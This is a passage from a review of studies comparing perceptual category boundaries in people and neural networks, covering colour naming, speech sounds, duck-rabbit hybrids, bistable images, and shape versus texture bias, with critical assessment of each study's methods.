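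Networks can also be similar even when they put chips in different categories. Before a chip is assigned to a category, each network has a graded score for every pair of categories, which measures how strongly the chip fits one over the other. Across the layers of the CLIP and ImageNet networks, these scores had an average correlation of 0.63, although the final categories matched for only 54% of chips. Near a boundary, a small difference in score is enough to change the category.

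Gokan and Shapiro (2026), in *Alignment and Refinement*, reached a compatible conclusion about language by measuring how 21 networks responded to patches that differed only in hue. Language made the networks agree more with one another and strengthened distinctions already weakly present in networks trained on images alone, but it did not create new categories.

### Names, thresholds and degrees of membership

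Tests on newer models disagree about how human-like their colour perception is, largely because they measure different things. The simplest test is to ask a model to name a colour. Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, did this with six open VLMs of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models gave the human name 83% to 100% of the time on 111 Munsell chips that people name consistently, and 64% to 83% of the time on the full set of 330.

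For the full set of chips, Gomez-Villa and colleagues compared the models with a different reference, two formulas fitted to human naming, one of them from *NICE* (Parraga and Akbarinia, 2016). Such a formula assigns each chip a single name, even when people use several, so some of the models' "errors" are probably names that many people would also use.

The researchers also showed the models 957 colours and let them name each one freely 100 times. All the models used a core of 21 terms, which made up 68% of the answers. According to classic studies, people have eleven basic colour terms: black, white, red, green, yellow, blue, brown, purple, pink, orange and grey. The two numbers are hard to compare, because people also use many non-basic terms when they can answer freely. The models differed more in the terms they used beyond this core. GLM4.1V called a wide range of blues "blue", whereas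 Qwen2.5 divided them into "light blue", "blue" and "dark blue".

A larger vocabulary came with less consistency. Qwen2.5 had 14 names that it gave to at least one colour in half or more of its answers, but only two that it gave to a colour all 100 times. For GLM4.1V, the figures were 30 and 24. An average boundary for Qwen2.5 would therefore hide a lot of variation between its answers.

A different kind of test measures a *discrimination threshold*, the smallest difference in colour that an observer can detect. *Vision Language Models Inherit Human Color Perception* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B in over 68,000 trials, using odd-one-out, same-or-different and matching tasks. CIEDE2000, a standard colour-difference formula designed to match human perception, was the best predictor of which colours the models could tell apart, even though they receive exact pixel values and could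 in principle detect differences far too small for people to see. It outperformed every distance computed from the pixel values, but fitted less well when the colours also differed in lightness.

In Qwen3-VL-8B, this human-like structure was absent from the first processing step. Distances at that step followed pixel values closely (R² = 0.97) and CIEDE2000 much less closely (0.46), so the later layers must have created the structure. According to the paper, the models inherited human colour perception from the people who produced their training data. That is plausible, but a good fit to CIEDE2000 does not show where the structure came from.

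Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?*, appear to contradict this result. They examined about 50 networks that turn images into internal representations. Around each of 18 reference colours, they sampled 250 colours that people cannot tell from the reference, according to the CIEDE2000 colour-difference formula, and 250 that people can. They then compared the 250 colours that each network represented as nearest to the reference with the 250 that people cannot tell from it, dividing the number of colours in both sets by the number in either. The best network scored only about 0.22.

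The best network's score of 0.22 is below chance. A random choice of 250 colours would include about 125 of the human set, for an overlap of 125/375, or 0.33, but the best network picked only about 90. A network that represents similar colours similarly should beat chance, because the human set surrounds the reference colour. Every network scored below chance, which points to a problem in the sampling or scoring rather than to poor colour vision. The study's similarity maps are more informative. They show that the networks are more sensitive to colour changes in some directions than in others, and that these directions often partly match the human ones.

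In *Beyond Color Geometry*, Igali and Shamoi (2026) tested degrees of category membership instead. A dark, dull red, for example, might count partly as red and partly as grey. They compared eleven image networks with COLIBRI, a model fitted to a survey of 2,496 people that gives each colour a degree of membership in 86 overlapping categories. The networks all did about equally well when the comparison used only each colour's strongest category. Two masked autoencoders did clearly better than the rest on the full pattern of memberships, with a correlation of 0.67 against 0.58 for the best of the others. Masked autoencoders learn by filling in hidden parts of pictures, without labels or captions.

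The masked autoencoders' lead grew after Igali and Shamoi removed the part of the agreement that CIEDE2000 could explain. The autoencoders then scored about 0.46 and the next best network 0.28. Their training task could explain this lead, because COLIBRI calculates its memberships from hue, saturation and intensity, which are simple functions of the pixel values. A network that has to reconstruct pixels may preserve these quantities whether or not it organises colours as people do. The networks also differed in their training data and other details, as Igali and Shamoi acknowledge. The lead therefore may not mean that networks can learn graded human categories best without language, which would be the opposite of what Akbarinia's scores suggest.

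### How thresholds can match when names do not

Observers who represent stimuli identically can still place their boundaries differently, and colour names also depend on which words are available. Two observers with identical discrimination thresholds might switch from green to blue at different hue angles, one at 155 degrees and the other at 192. Both will notice the same small changes around 170 degrees, but the first will call that colour blue and the second will call it green. If the second observer starts to use "turquoise" for hues between green and blue, that observer will have two boundaries instead of one, with no change in thresholds.

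People can have different names for two colours without being especially sensitive to the difference between them. Russian, Italian and Japanese each have two terms for the range that English speakers call blue, but Akbarinia cites experiments in which speakers of such languages discriminated colours in much the same way as other people. *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects* (2024) found no peak in sensitivity at the boundary between purple and pink, whatever the size of the colour difference.

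Even when sensitivity peaks at a category boundary, the boundary may not be the cause. Many experiments on categorical perception of colour have used blue and green. According to *Swiping colors in virtual reality* (2026), the boundary between them lies along one of the axes on which the early visual system compares signals from the eye's colour receptors, and sensitivity is naturally higher there. The category effect often disappears when experimenters choose colours that are equally easy to tell apart. A model with human-like discrimination thresholds could therefore show a peak between blue and green without having a human-like category boundary.

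No study has yet shown that a single model both matches human thresholds and diverges from human colour names, and none gave both tests to the same VLMs. The VLMs that matched human thresholds were newer than those that diverged on names, so Gemini 3 Flash may name unusual colours much as people do.

### How much do people differ?

A model's mismatch with the average person is less surprising when people's own boundaries vary widely. *Ensemble percepts of colored targets among distractors are influenced by hue similarity* reports individual boundaries between green and blue ranging from 155 to about 192 degrees of hue, with a mean of 168. The mean boundary between yellow and green was 78 degrees, so the average green region was 90 degrees wide, and the range of individual green-blue boundaries was about two-fifths of that width. A model that switched from green to blue at 185 degrees would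 be 17 degrees from the average but still within the human range.

People still disagree about colour names when their vocabulary is restricted. *Colour categories are reflected in sensory stages of colour perception* cites a study in which native speakers of American English could use only the eleven basic terms. They all gave the same name to just 31% of the 330 samples. People also choose different colours as the best example of a category, and Parraga and Akbarinia note that speakers of different languages sometimes agree on this more closely than speakers of the same language. Some of the variation may be physical. The lens and the pigment in front of the retina absorb different amounts of short-wavelength light in different people, and the light-sensitive pigments in the retina vary with a person's genes.

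Agreement also depends on the colour. In *Not All Color Categories Are Equally Stable*, Toganas, Yerkin and colleagues (2026) asked 92 people to name 18 samples freely in Kazakh, Russian or English. The samples came from the "red", "yellow" and "green" categories of COLIBRI. People used the expected name for 66% of the greens, 46% of the reds and 39% of the yellows. Agreement was 74% for strong colours and 25% for dull ones.

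Some of these differences come from language. Most answers were in Russian, and 12% of those for green samples used a term derived from "lettuce", which the researchers counted as a separate category. Other differences show a weakness in using COLIBRI's hue labels as the reference. People called a yellow of medium saturation and intensity "yellow" in only 4% of answers, so a network that called it brown or mustard would agree with people better than one that followed the hue label.

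Agreement between groups of people is a fairer target for models than perfect agreement with an average. Akbarinia compared the networks' graded preferences with naming data from British and German adults. The two groups correlated with each other at 0.67. CLIP's language layers reached 0.65 and its vision layers 0.63, so by this measure CLIP resembles people about as much as the two groups resemble each other. The networks trained only on ImageNet reached just 0.35, although they matched up to 76% of the chips when only the top category for each chip counted.

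The two scores can differ because the 209 chips in that test all had an agreed category in at least one of the earlier human studies, so the test probably left out many of the most ambiguous colours. A high score on these chips shows that a network has roughly the right regions, but it is weaker evidence that the boundaries are in exactly the right place.

### A speech boundary that moves

The boundary between two speech sounds depends on the sounds around them. English words can begin with "tr" but not "tl", and with "sl" but not "sr". When Massaro and Cohen played listeners sounds between /l/ and /r/ after other consonants, the listeners tended to hear an ambiguous sound as /r/ after /t/ and as /l/ after /s/, in line with what English allows.

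In *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models*, de Heer Kloots and Zuidema (2024) adapted this experiment for wav2vec 2.0, a network that first learns from unlabelled recordings by predicting hidden stretches of sound. Developers can then train it further (*fine-tune* it) on transcribed speech so that it outputs letters. The researchers used two synthetic voices to make series of 11 sounds, numbered 0 to 10, that changed from "lih" to "rih". They played each series to the model on its own and after /t/, /s/ or /v/.

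The fine-tuned model's boundary was measured by comparing the probabilities of the letters L and R. Without a preceding consonant, the model switched from L to R at step 5. It switched at step 4 after /t/ and at step 6 after /s/, so the boundary moved in the same direction as it does for people. At some of the middle steps, the model's most likely letter was neither L nor R, which can't be seen by comparing only those two.

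For models without fine-tuning, which output no letters, the researchers compared the internal representation of each sound X with those of the clear /r/ and the clear /l/:

similarity to R = 1 − D(X, R) / [D(X, R) + D(X, L)]

This method uses the distances between a sound's representation and those of /r/ and /l/. The sound's similarity to /r/ is 1 minus the fraction of the total distance that separates it from /r/. If it is 0.1 away from /r/ and 0.3 away from /l/, its similarity to /r/ is 1 − 0.1/0.4, or 0.75. The boundary is where this similarity equals 0.5. In the fine-tuned model, it fell at the same step as the boundary based on letters.

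The model trained only on unlabelled speech showed the same bias more weakly, starting around the fourth or fifth of its 12 main layers. The two controls, an untrained copy and a copy trained on everyday sounds other than speech, did not show it. Training on English speech therefore seems to have been enough to move the boundary, even without transcripts. No listeners heard these series, so it is unknown how closely the size of the shift matches that in people.

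### Where learning from sound alone falls short

A later study suggests that this result does not extend to all kinds of context. Mandarin uses pitch to distinguish words, so the syllable "ba" can mean "to take" with a low falling tone (Tone 3) or "father" with a high falling tone (Tone 4). When the previous syllable ends on a high pitch, speakers start Tone 3 higher than usual, which makes it sound more like Tone 4. Listeners compensate by hearing ambiguous syllables as Tone 3 more often after a high ending and as Tone 4 more often after a low ending. Their answers to syllables played alone fall in between.

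In *Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models*, Kirby, Krehan and Gubian (2026) tested wav2vec 2.0 for the same effect. They made about 13,700 series of 14 steps each from recordings of 40 speakers. They tested one version of the model trained on 1,000 hours of Mandarin without transcripts, and another that was then fine-tuned on 178 hours with transcripts. Using the same measure of distance as the English study, they found no compensation at any layer of the first version. The fine-tuned version shifted a little in its later layers, but unlike listeners, who treat the two tones with high endings alike, it grouped one of them with the tone that ends low.

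Kirby and colleagues also trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict the tone from a model's internal representations. These did show some compensation, most clearly in the eighth layer of the fine-tuned model. But for syllables played alone, the probes never produced the usual S-shaped curve, and those trained on the fine-tuned model were strongly biased towards Tone 4 at every step. This may be partly an artefact of training the probes on syllables in full sentences.

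Probes are also easy to over-interpret. *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information* (Martin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023) used them on HuBERT, another model that learns from unlabelled recordings. The "p" in "speak" sounds much like the "b" in "beak", but English speakers treat it as a /p/. Probes could recover both the physical differences between sounds and their English categories from HuBERT almost perfectly. They also performed above chance on an untrained copy with random weights. A probe's success can therefore come partly from the probe itself learning from the many numbers the network supplies.

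The English and Mandarin results may differ because pitch is harder to interpret. As Kirby and colleagues point out, pitch also varies with the speaker and the melody of the sentence, so the previous tone is only one of many possible reasons for a syllable to start high. The two tasks also require different kinds of knowledge. To prefer "tr" to "tl", a model only needs to know which sequences are common, which it learns by predicting hidden stretches of sound. To compensate for tone, it has to work out how one syllable has distorted the next.

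These models also show little sign of dividing sounds as speakers of a particular language do. People become worse at distinguishing sounds that their own language does not separate. *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025) reviews earlier work and reports no such effect in HuBERT or wav2vec 2.0 after training on clean speech. A third model, CPC, did show the effect with clean speech, but not with noisy recordings of adults talking to children. The HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 results count against the expectation that training on English speech is enough to give these models an English listener's boundaries.

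### Sharp boundaries without labels

Training without labels can still produce sharp boundaries. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Sylber*, built a speech model that finds syllables in unlabelled recordings and learns to represent each as a single unit. To test how categorical these representations were, they used a synthesiser that simulates mouth movements to make a 51-step series between the words in each of 52 rhyming pairs, such as "ball" and "mall". They adjusted the ends of each series by ear so that the perceived boundary fell near the middle.

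Their *discriminability index* measures how often one would assign a sound to the wrong word when judging by its similarity to the two ends. If the similarities jump at the middle, the index is close to 0. If they change steadily, the risk of error rises from 0 at either end to 0.5 in the middle, averaging 0.25. Random guessing would give 0.5. Sylber scored 0.112, compared with 0.141 for HuBERT, 0.174 for wav2vec 2.0 and 0.196 for a standard description of the sound's frequencies.

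Cho and colleagues take the low score as a sign of human-like categorical perception. The score shows that Sylber's representations change abruptly, which is useful for compressing speech into a small set of units. It is doubtful that this makes the model more human-like, because listeners also perceive graded differences between sounds within a category. The index also combines all 52 pairs into a single number, so it does not show where on each series a model switched. To compare where models and listeners switch, the researchers would have needed to measure listeners' boundaries on the same series instead of setting them by ear.

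### Are labels or language necessary?

Networks can develop roughly human-like boundaries for both colour and speech without learning the names of the categories. The object-recognition network was given no colour names, and wav2vec 2.0 shifted its boundary between /l/ and /r/ without transcripts. Training with labels or language usually made the boundaries more like people's. CLIP agreed with people on more colour chips than the image-only networks did. Fine-tuning strengthened the English effect, and the distance measure for Mandarin shifted only after fine-tuning.

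The evidence from speech is easier to interpret, because the two English models were the same network before and after training on transcripts. The colour models trained with captions were also trained on different images from those trained without captions. "Without labels" also means different things for speech and colour. ImageNet has no colour labels, but people sorted its photographs by object, and objects such as bananas and strawberries have typical colours. The masked autoencoders avoid this problem, but the evidence that their categories are human-like depends on COLIBRI.

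Language may matter most for boundaries that perception does not already favour. The boundary between purple and pink is the clearest candidate. The middle layer of Akbarinia's example network merged the two colours until language separated them, and adults show no peak in sensitivity between them. *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects* also cites evidence that infants have categories for red, yellow, green, blue and purple before they can speak, but none for pink.

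## Where do models and people switch on in-between images?

No physical scale like wavelength or voice onset time runs from a duck to a rabbit, so experimenters have to generate the images in between.

### From duck to rabbit

Hu and colleagues made their images with Stable Diffusion, a program that draws pictures from text. It uses the text network of CLIP to turn a phrase into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the phrase's meaning. The researchers mixed the embeddings of "a duck" and "a rabbit":

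mixture = (1 − α) × duck + α × rabbit

The program draws a duck when α is 0, a rabbit when α is 1, and a hybrid in between. Hu and colleagues used five values of α, from 0.3 to 0.7, and six settings of the *guidance scale*, which controls how closely the picture follows the text. With ten random starting points for each combination, they had 300 images.

Nineteen people saw each image for half a second and then chose "duck" or "rabbit". The researchers ran eight classifiers trained on ImageNet on the same images and drew 19 sets of simulated responses from each classifier's probabilities. They fitted a psychometric function to each real and simulated participant's responses at each guidance scale. They then repeated the experiment with elephants and rabbits, using 20 other people.

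The table shows the results for people and six of the classifiers, averaged over the guidance scales. A slope of 6 means that raising α by 0.05 near the boundary adds about 30 percentage points to the share of "rabbit" answers.

| Observer | Duck–rabbit boundary | Duck–rabbit slope | Elephant–rabbit boundary | Elephant–rabbit slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.48 | 6.0 | 0.50 | 6.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.44 | 7.6 | 0.46 | 6.5 |
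| ConvNeXt | 0.43 | 7.8 | 0.47 | 7.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.43 | 7.7 | 0.49 | 6.4 |
| AlexNet | 0.43 | 5.2 | 0.52 | 5.8 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.41 | 7.6 | 0.48 | 7.2 |
| CORnet-S | 0.41 | 6.9 | 0.47 | 6.7 |

On images between duck and rabbit, every classifier switched to "rabbit" earlier than people did, at every guidance scale. CORnet-S, whose design imitates the brain's visual system, was among the furthest from people. On images between elephant and rabbit, the gap between classifiers and people was much smaller, and AlexNet switched later than people did. At the lowest guidance scale, people's elephant–rabbit boundary was 0.526, and seven of the eight classifiers had boundaries closer to the midpoint of 0.5.

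The difference in slope is also less consistent than the averages suggest. Eight classifiers at six guidance scales give 48 comparisons with people for each pair of animals. The classifier had the steeper curve in 45 of them for duck and rabbit, but in only 33 for elephant and rabbit. The published confidence intervals for the slopes are little help, because most don't contain the slope estimate they were calculated for. For example, one human slope of 6.20 has an interval from 4.39 to 5.89.

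### Is the midpoint neutral?

Hu and colleagues describe people as less biased than the classifiers because the human boundary was usually closer to α = 0.5. But 0.5 is only the halfway point between two lists of numbers in CLIP, and the image generated from it may not look half duck and half rabbit. If Stable Diffusion starts to draw long ears at α = 0.4, an unbiased observer will switch before 0.5, and the classifiers' boundaries might then be less biased than the human one.

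The gap between people and classifiers doesn't depend on this assumption, since both saw the same images, but it did depend on the generator's settings. As the guidance scale rose from its lowest to its highest value, AlexNet's duck–rabbit boundary moved from 0.36 to 0.46 and MobileNetV3's from 0.38 to 0.43, while people's stayed between 0.47 and 0.49. Hu and colleagues leave open whether the gap comes from the classifiers' training or from peculiarities of the generated images. They did rule out a general failure to recognise generated animals, since seven classifiers correctly labelled all 120 pictures of pure ducks and rabbits and AlexNet missed one.

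The choice of labels could also explain part of the gap, though the researchers did not test this. They used only two ImageNet labels for ducks, "drake" and "red-breasted merganser". A classifier that is unsure about a duck-like hybrid may assign much of its probability to "goose" or another bird, and the calculation discards that share. The three rabbit labels cover rabbits more fully, so the calculation could be biased toward "rabbit".

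The classifiers' steeper slopes are weaker evidence of a real difference, because they depend on the classifiers' temperature. On the pure ducks and rabbits, the classifiers gave the correct animal an average probability of 98% to nearly 100%, after rescaling to the two animals. The experiment did not address the classifiers' *calibration*, which is whether answers given a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time. Hu and colleagues suggest that people's curves may be shallower because of internal noise, different decision strategies or fatigue.

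The simulated participants can also make the classifier results look more certain than they are. All 19 are random draws from the same fixed probabilities, so their close agreement doesn't show that the classifier would have the same boundary on a new set of hybrids.

### Two Japanese characters

In *Shape vs. Context*, Haraguchi (2026) gave people and two VLMs, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, almost the same test. They labelled in-between images of the Japanese characters ソ ("so") and ン ("n"), which differ mainly in the angle of their strokes. Haraguchi generated the images with an autoencoder, as Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal did for their digit series, and trained it on 364 fonts. The test used 15 evenly spaced images in each of ten fonts. Thirty people labelled all 150 images, and each model labelled every image ten times.

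The share of "n" answers rose smoothly for people and reached nearly 100% at the end of the series. Gemini's share also rose but levelled off lower. GPT's share rose and then fell at the final image, which was the clearest "n", so a single boundary describes its answers poorly.

Haraguchi chose one image, at α = 0.429, on which people were about evenly divided between "so" and "n". Gemini answered "n" in about 40% of its ten tries, and GPT answered "so" every time. With so few tries, Gemini's result is compatible with an even split. GPT's is not, because a model that picked at random would answer "so" ten times in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts.

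Haraguchi then placed this image in whole words and asked roughly 390 people and both models to choose each word's reading. In ワイン ("wine"), for example, reading the last character as "so" would give the non-word "waiso". In words that need an "n", people and both models mostly chose "n", although GPT had never chosen it for the character alone. In words that need a "so", people and Gemini mostly chose "so", but GPT leaned slightly towards "n". GPT's preference for "so" when it saw the character alone therefore did not predict how it would read the character in a word.

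Some words also contained a clear "so" or "n" elsewhere, as マラソン ("marathon") does. Among these words, neither model differed significantly from people on those that need a "so". Both still differed on those that need an "n", where Gemini chose "n" almost every time and people occasionally chose "so". The extra character gives the reader a shape to compare with, but it also makes a different word, so the experiment can't show which of the two helped. Haraguchi proposes testing made-up words to separate these effects.

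### Why were the VLM curves shallower?

Both VLMs switched more gradually than people, whereas most of the classifiers had switched more sharply. This may be partly because the VLMs did not reach 100% "n" even at the end of the series. Haraguchi fitted logistic curves that could shift for each participant and font but had to approach 100%. If a model levels off at 80%, fitting such a curve makes its slope look shallower, much as a single lapse did in Wichmann and Hill's example. Hu and colleagues allowed for lapses in their fits.

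Averaging over fonts could have the same effect. If a model switches abruptly in every font, but at the fifth step in some and the tenth in others, its average curve will rise gradually. Separate curves for each font would show whether this happened, but ten answers per image give only rough estimates.

The models may also have trouble seeing the difference. Telling ソ from ン requires a precise judgement of angle, while ducks and rabbits differ in many ways. If a VLM's image network loses some detail about angle, its answers will be less consistent near the boundary. This would not explain why GPT moved back towards "so" on the clearest "n". That looks more like a bias towards one answer or a problem with that image.

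The two studies also obtained answers differently. Haraguchi counted the VLMs' choices, while Hu and colleagues used the classifiers' probabilities. The opposite results for slope therefore don't show that VLMs have less sharply defined categories than classifiers. To test that, researchers would need to show both kinds of model the same images.

### One image, two readings

A blend of a duck and a rabbit may look like neither animal. The classic duck–rabbit drawing can look like a complete duck or a complete rabbit, but people usually see only one at a time. Psychologists call such images *bistable*. Even if people answer "duck" to the drawing half the time, each of them may have seen a clear duck or a clear rabbit.

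An early test gave little sign that VLMs handle these images as people do. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images* (Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch, 2024) tested 12 VLMs on 29 images. Most models strongly favoured one reading. Changing an image's brightness, tint or resolution usually made little difference, while rotating it or rewording the question often mattered more. For most images, however, the models were compared with the first impressions of only three students. A stronger comparison used eight versions of Rubin's vase, a picture that can also be seen as two faces. Earlier researchers had shown these versions to 70 people. People favoured the vase in two versions where the faces blend into a continuous background, but the models did not.

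*(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues, 2026) found more resemblance than earlier work by testing what changes the answers of five VLMs from the LLaVA family. A slight rotation of the duck–rabbit drawing changed the favoured answer from duck to rabbit. A red circle near the duck's beak made "duck" more likely, and one near the rabbit's mouth made "rabbit" more likely, which roughly matches where people look when they see each animal. Adding "It's Easter" to the question also favoured the rabbit, and people in an earlier study were likewise more likely to see the rabbit at Easter. The hints had almost no effect on pictures that showed only the animal they didn't favour.

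The models might have memorised such a famous drawing, so Takatsuki and colleagues also generated 50 new images that show a different animal when turned by 90 degrees. Depending on the model, 37 to 44 of these had a clear angle at which the top answer changed. Near that angle, the model they examined most closely assigned only about 10% probability to answers naming more than one animal, compared with at least 98% for pictures with a real duck and a real rabbit side by side. The model therefore tended to give a single reading, as people do.

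These results show that some influences push models and people in the same direction, but not that the two switch at the same angle. The human data came from earlier experiments, and no one viewed the new images under the same conditions as the models. The experiments also did not test whether a model's interpretation changes over time. People who keep looking at the drawing see it flip back and forth, whereas these models encode a fixed image once. Asking a model again may produce a different answer, but Takatsuki and colleagues caution that this would not be a perceptual switch.

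Forcing a choice can also create a boundary where a model would otherwise name neither category. Agate (2026), in *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, collected 40 descriptions of each of 83 bistable images from LLaVA-1.6-7B. For ten images, at least 95% of the descriptions were neutral between the two readings. For example, the model called a Necker cube "a wireframe drawing of a cube" without saying whether it was seen from above or below. When Agate asked the model to choose between two readings, it did so for all ten images, favouring one reading at least 70% of the time for seven of them and splitting about evenly on the other three. An even split can therefore come from a model that hardly uses either category when it describes the image freely.

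Agate also looked for internal features associated with each reading and found both sets active for 50 of 69 images. This suggests that the model's image network represents both readings and the language network selects one. But the test counted a set as active if it exceeded its median level for pictures of the opposite reading. By that standard, up to half of ordinary duck pictures would count as having active rabbit features. The evidence is stronger for the duck–rabbit images, since both sets were active for all 12.

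### Starting from the network's boundary

In the experiments above, researchers began with a series of images and looked for the boundary. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, instead generated images on a network's boundary and then asked people what they saw.

Their method uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. At each step, the researchers adjusted the picture so that a classifier would give equal probability to two chosen digits, such as 3 and 7. In a second version, they adjusted it so that two classifiers would favour different digits. The diffusion model was trained on handwritten digits, so the pictures still looked like handwriting. The researchers also trained a network on people's judgements of whether an image was a digit at all, and used it to filter out meaningless scribbles.

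They showed 20,000 of these images to 400 people, who labelled each one as a digit from 0 to 9. After dropping 154 people who had failed too many easy check trials, they published the answers of the other 246 as a dataset called variMNIST. It contains about 19,950 images and, according to the main text, 116,715 answers. (The paper gives slightly different totals in different places.)

Many of the images divided people, but roughly half produced little or no disagreement, so an image on a network's boundary is often well inside a category for people. More than 35% of the images between 1 and 7, 1 and 2, or 4 and 9 met the researchers' criterion for dividing people between the two intended digits, compared with fewer than 3% of those between 1 and 8, 2 and 9, or 7 and 8. The classifiers have boundaries between all these pairs, but for some pairs the method found almost no images that people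 see as ambiguous.

The criterion was also lenient. The two digits together had to receive at least 80% of the answers, and the less popular one at least 10%. Images had about six answers on average, so one person choosing the second digit was usually enough. Some of these answers must have been slips, since participants could stay in the dataset after failing up to 30% of the check trials. If 5% of all answers were slips, about a quarter of images with six answers would contain at least one slip.

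In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to facial expressions. They generated faces between pairs of six emotions, such as fear and surprise, and showed each for a fifth of a second. Their dataset, varEmotion, has 1,678 images and 22,450 answers from 66 people, or about 13 per image. Nearly every image produced some disagreement.

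The faces seem more ambiguous than the digits, but the datasets are hard to compare. More answers per image make disagreement more likely to appear, and the digits stayed on the screen until people responded. Facial expressions may also be hard to name even when they are far from a network's boundary. To measure the boundary's effect, the same participants would need to label matched faces from well inside the network's categories.

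### Can a model learn one person's boundary?

People may disagree about an image because their category boundaries differ or because they are all guessing. If their boundaries differ, a model trained on one person's answers should predict that person's later answers better than a model trained on the whole group's answers.

Wei and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning classifiers in two stages, first on everyone's answers and then with extra weight on one person's. They held back a fifth of the data for testing. Training on the group raised accuracy in predicting people's answers by about 20 percentage points, and training on the individual added about 5 more. The second stage helped for 241 of the 246 participants, mostly on the images people disagreed about most. In a similar experiment with photograph-like images of nine kinds of object, the gains were about 4 and 2 points.

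Deng and colleagues found similar individual gains for facial expressions, from 1 to 3.5 points across three models, after group training had added 5 to 35 points. Most of the improvement in both studies therefore came from learning what people have in common.

Group training also made the models' uncertainty track disagreement among people more closely. For one digit classifier, the rank correlation between its uncertainty and the spread of human answers rose from 0.08 to 0.74. For one of the expression models, it rose from 0.26 to 0.85. The starting values were low partly because of how the researchers chose the images. They had selected digits for which a classifier's probabilities were nearly even, or for which two classifiers were confident, which limited how well the original uncertainty scores could track human disagreement.

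The most direct evidence for stable individual differences comes from a second experiment by Wei and colleagues, with 18 new participants. Each labelled 500 images, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on each person's answers. They then generated new images for pairs of participants, pushing one person's model towards one digit and the other person's towards another. When a pair split between the two digits, the split went in the predicted direction about 12 percentage points more often than with the original images, so the models had learned something about who would see which digit. But the new images produced splits only 3 points more often than the originals.

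A correct prediction may reflect a difference in how two people answer rather than in what they see. For example, a model would predict a participant who habitually answers "9" when unsure more easily after training on that person's answers. Wei and colleagues sorted their participants into eight clusters and found that a model trained on one person predicted others in the same cluster better than people outside it. That result is partly circular because they had formed the clusters based on how well the models predicted each participant.

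Neither study reports how often people gave the same answer when shown the same image again, so the noise ceiling for a model of one person is unknown.

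## Do models go by shape or by texture?

To learn whether an observer tells ducks from rabbits by the ears or the fur, a researcher needs a picture in which the two features indicate different animals. Psychologists call this a cue conflict. The best-known example in neural network research is a conflict between an object's shape and its surface texture.

### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, investigated how convolutional neural networks (CNNs) recognise objects. A CNN detects small patterns in an image and combines them over many layers. There were signs that a CNN could recognise objects without building up whole shapes, although many researchers assumed that it combined the patterns into a wheel, for example, and then a car. BagNet-9, a CNN that is limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, had the right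 answer among its top five predictions for 70% of ImageNet photographs.

The researchers collected 160 pictures of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories. Five categories were animals (bear, bird, cat, dog and elephant), five were vehicles (airplane, bicycle, boat, car and truck) and six were everyday objects (bottle, chair, clock, keyboard, knife and oven). They also collected 48 pictures of textures, three per category. Animal textures were usually patches of skin or fur. Textures for manufactured objects were often many copies of the object side by side, such as rows of bottles. The researchers kept only pictures that all four CNNs in the study classified correctly.

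They then made 1,280 *cue-conflict images* using *style transfer*, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. One image has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. In 80 of the images, the shape and texture come from the same category, so the analysis uses only the other 1,200.

Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture and told them that there was no right answer. For the CNNs, the researchers grouped ImageNet's 1,000 labels into the same 16 categories. Each observer's *shape bias* is

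shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. ResNet-50, a standard CNN, scored 22.1%, and the other three CNNs scored 17%, 31% and 43%. These percentages cover only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, so ResNet-50 gave the texture's category in 77.9% of those answers. Many answers matched neither, because a substantial share of the images were hard for both people and networks to recognise. Later papers often leave this out and say that such networks choose the texture on 70% to 80% of trials.

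ResNet-50's low score came at least partly from its training images. The same network reached 81% after training on ImageNet photographs that the researchers had repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a clue.

### How newer models score

Networks trained only on ImageNet still tend to go by texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six vision transformers, which split an image into patches and pass information between them. The models' shape bias ranged from 21% to 34% when they could answer with any ImageNet label.

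Models trained on images and text have a higher shape bias. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, tested VLMs from 2023 and 2024. When the VLMs had to choose from the 16 categories, their shape bias ranged from 53% to 74%. Their shape bias was similar when they described the image freely, apart from a few outliers such as one model at 38%. One version of CLIP, which many of these VLMs use as their image network, scored about 60% on its own.

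Most of a VLM's shape bias seems to come from its image network. Gavrikov and colleagues compared 11 VLMs with their own image networks and found a significant difference in shape bias in four cases. The VLM's bias was higher in two and lower in two, and the largest gap was 9.5 percentage points. These results give only modest support to their argument that adding a language model changes which cues a VLM uses.

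Networks with unusual training have the highest shape bias. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-50 on images that were blurred, pale and low in contrast at first, as they are for a newborn, and became clearer as training went on. Its shape bias was 90% to 94%, higher than that of every other model they tested, including several large VLMs.

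### Can a prompt change the answer?

Users can also tell a VLM which cue to use. Gavrikov and colleagues asked VLMs to identify either the shape or the texture in each cue-conflict image. Asking for the shape made little difference, while asking for the texture lowered the shape bias somewhat. The researchers then had a language model write prompts and revise them based on the resulting scores. For one VLM, InternVL-Chat 1.1, the best prompts for texture and for shape gave shape biases of 49% and 72%, respectively. They chose these prompts using the same images they used to report the scores, so the range might be narrower on new images.

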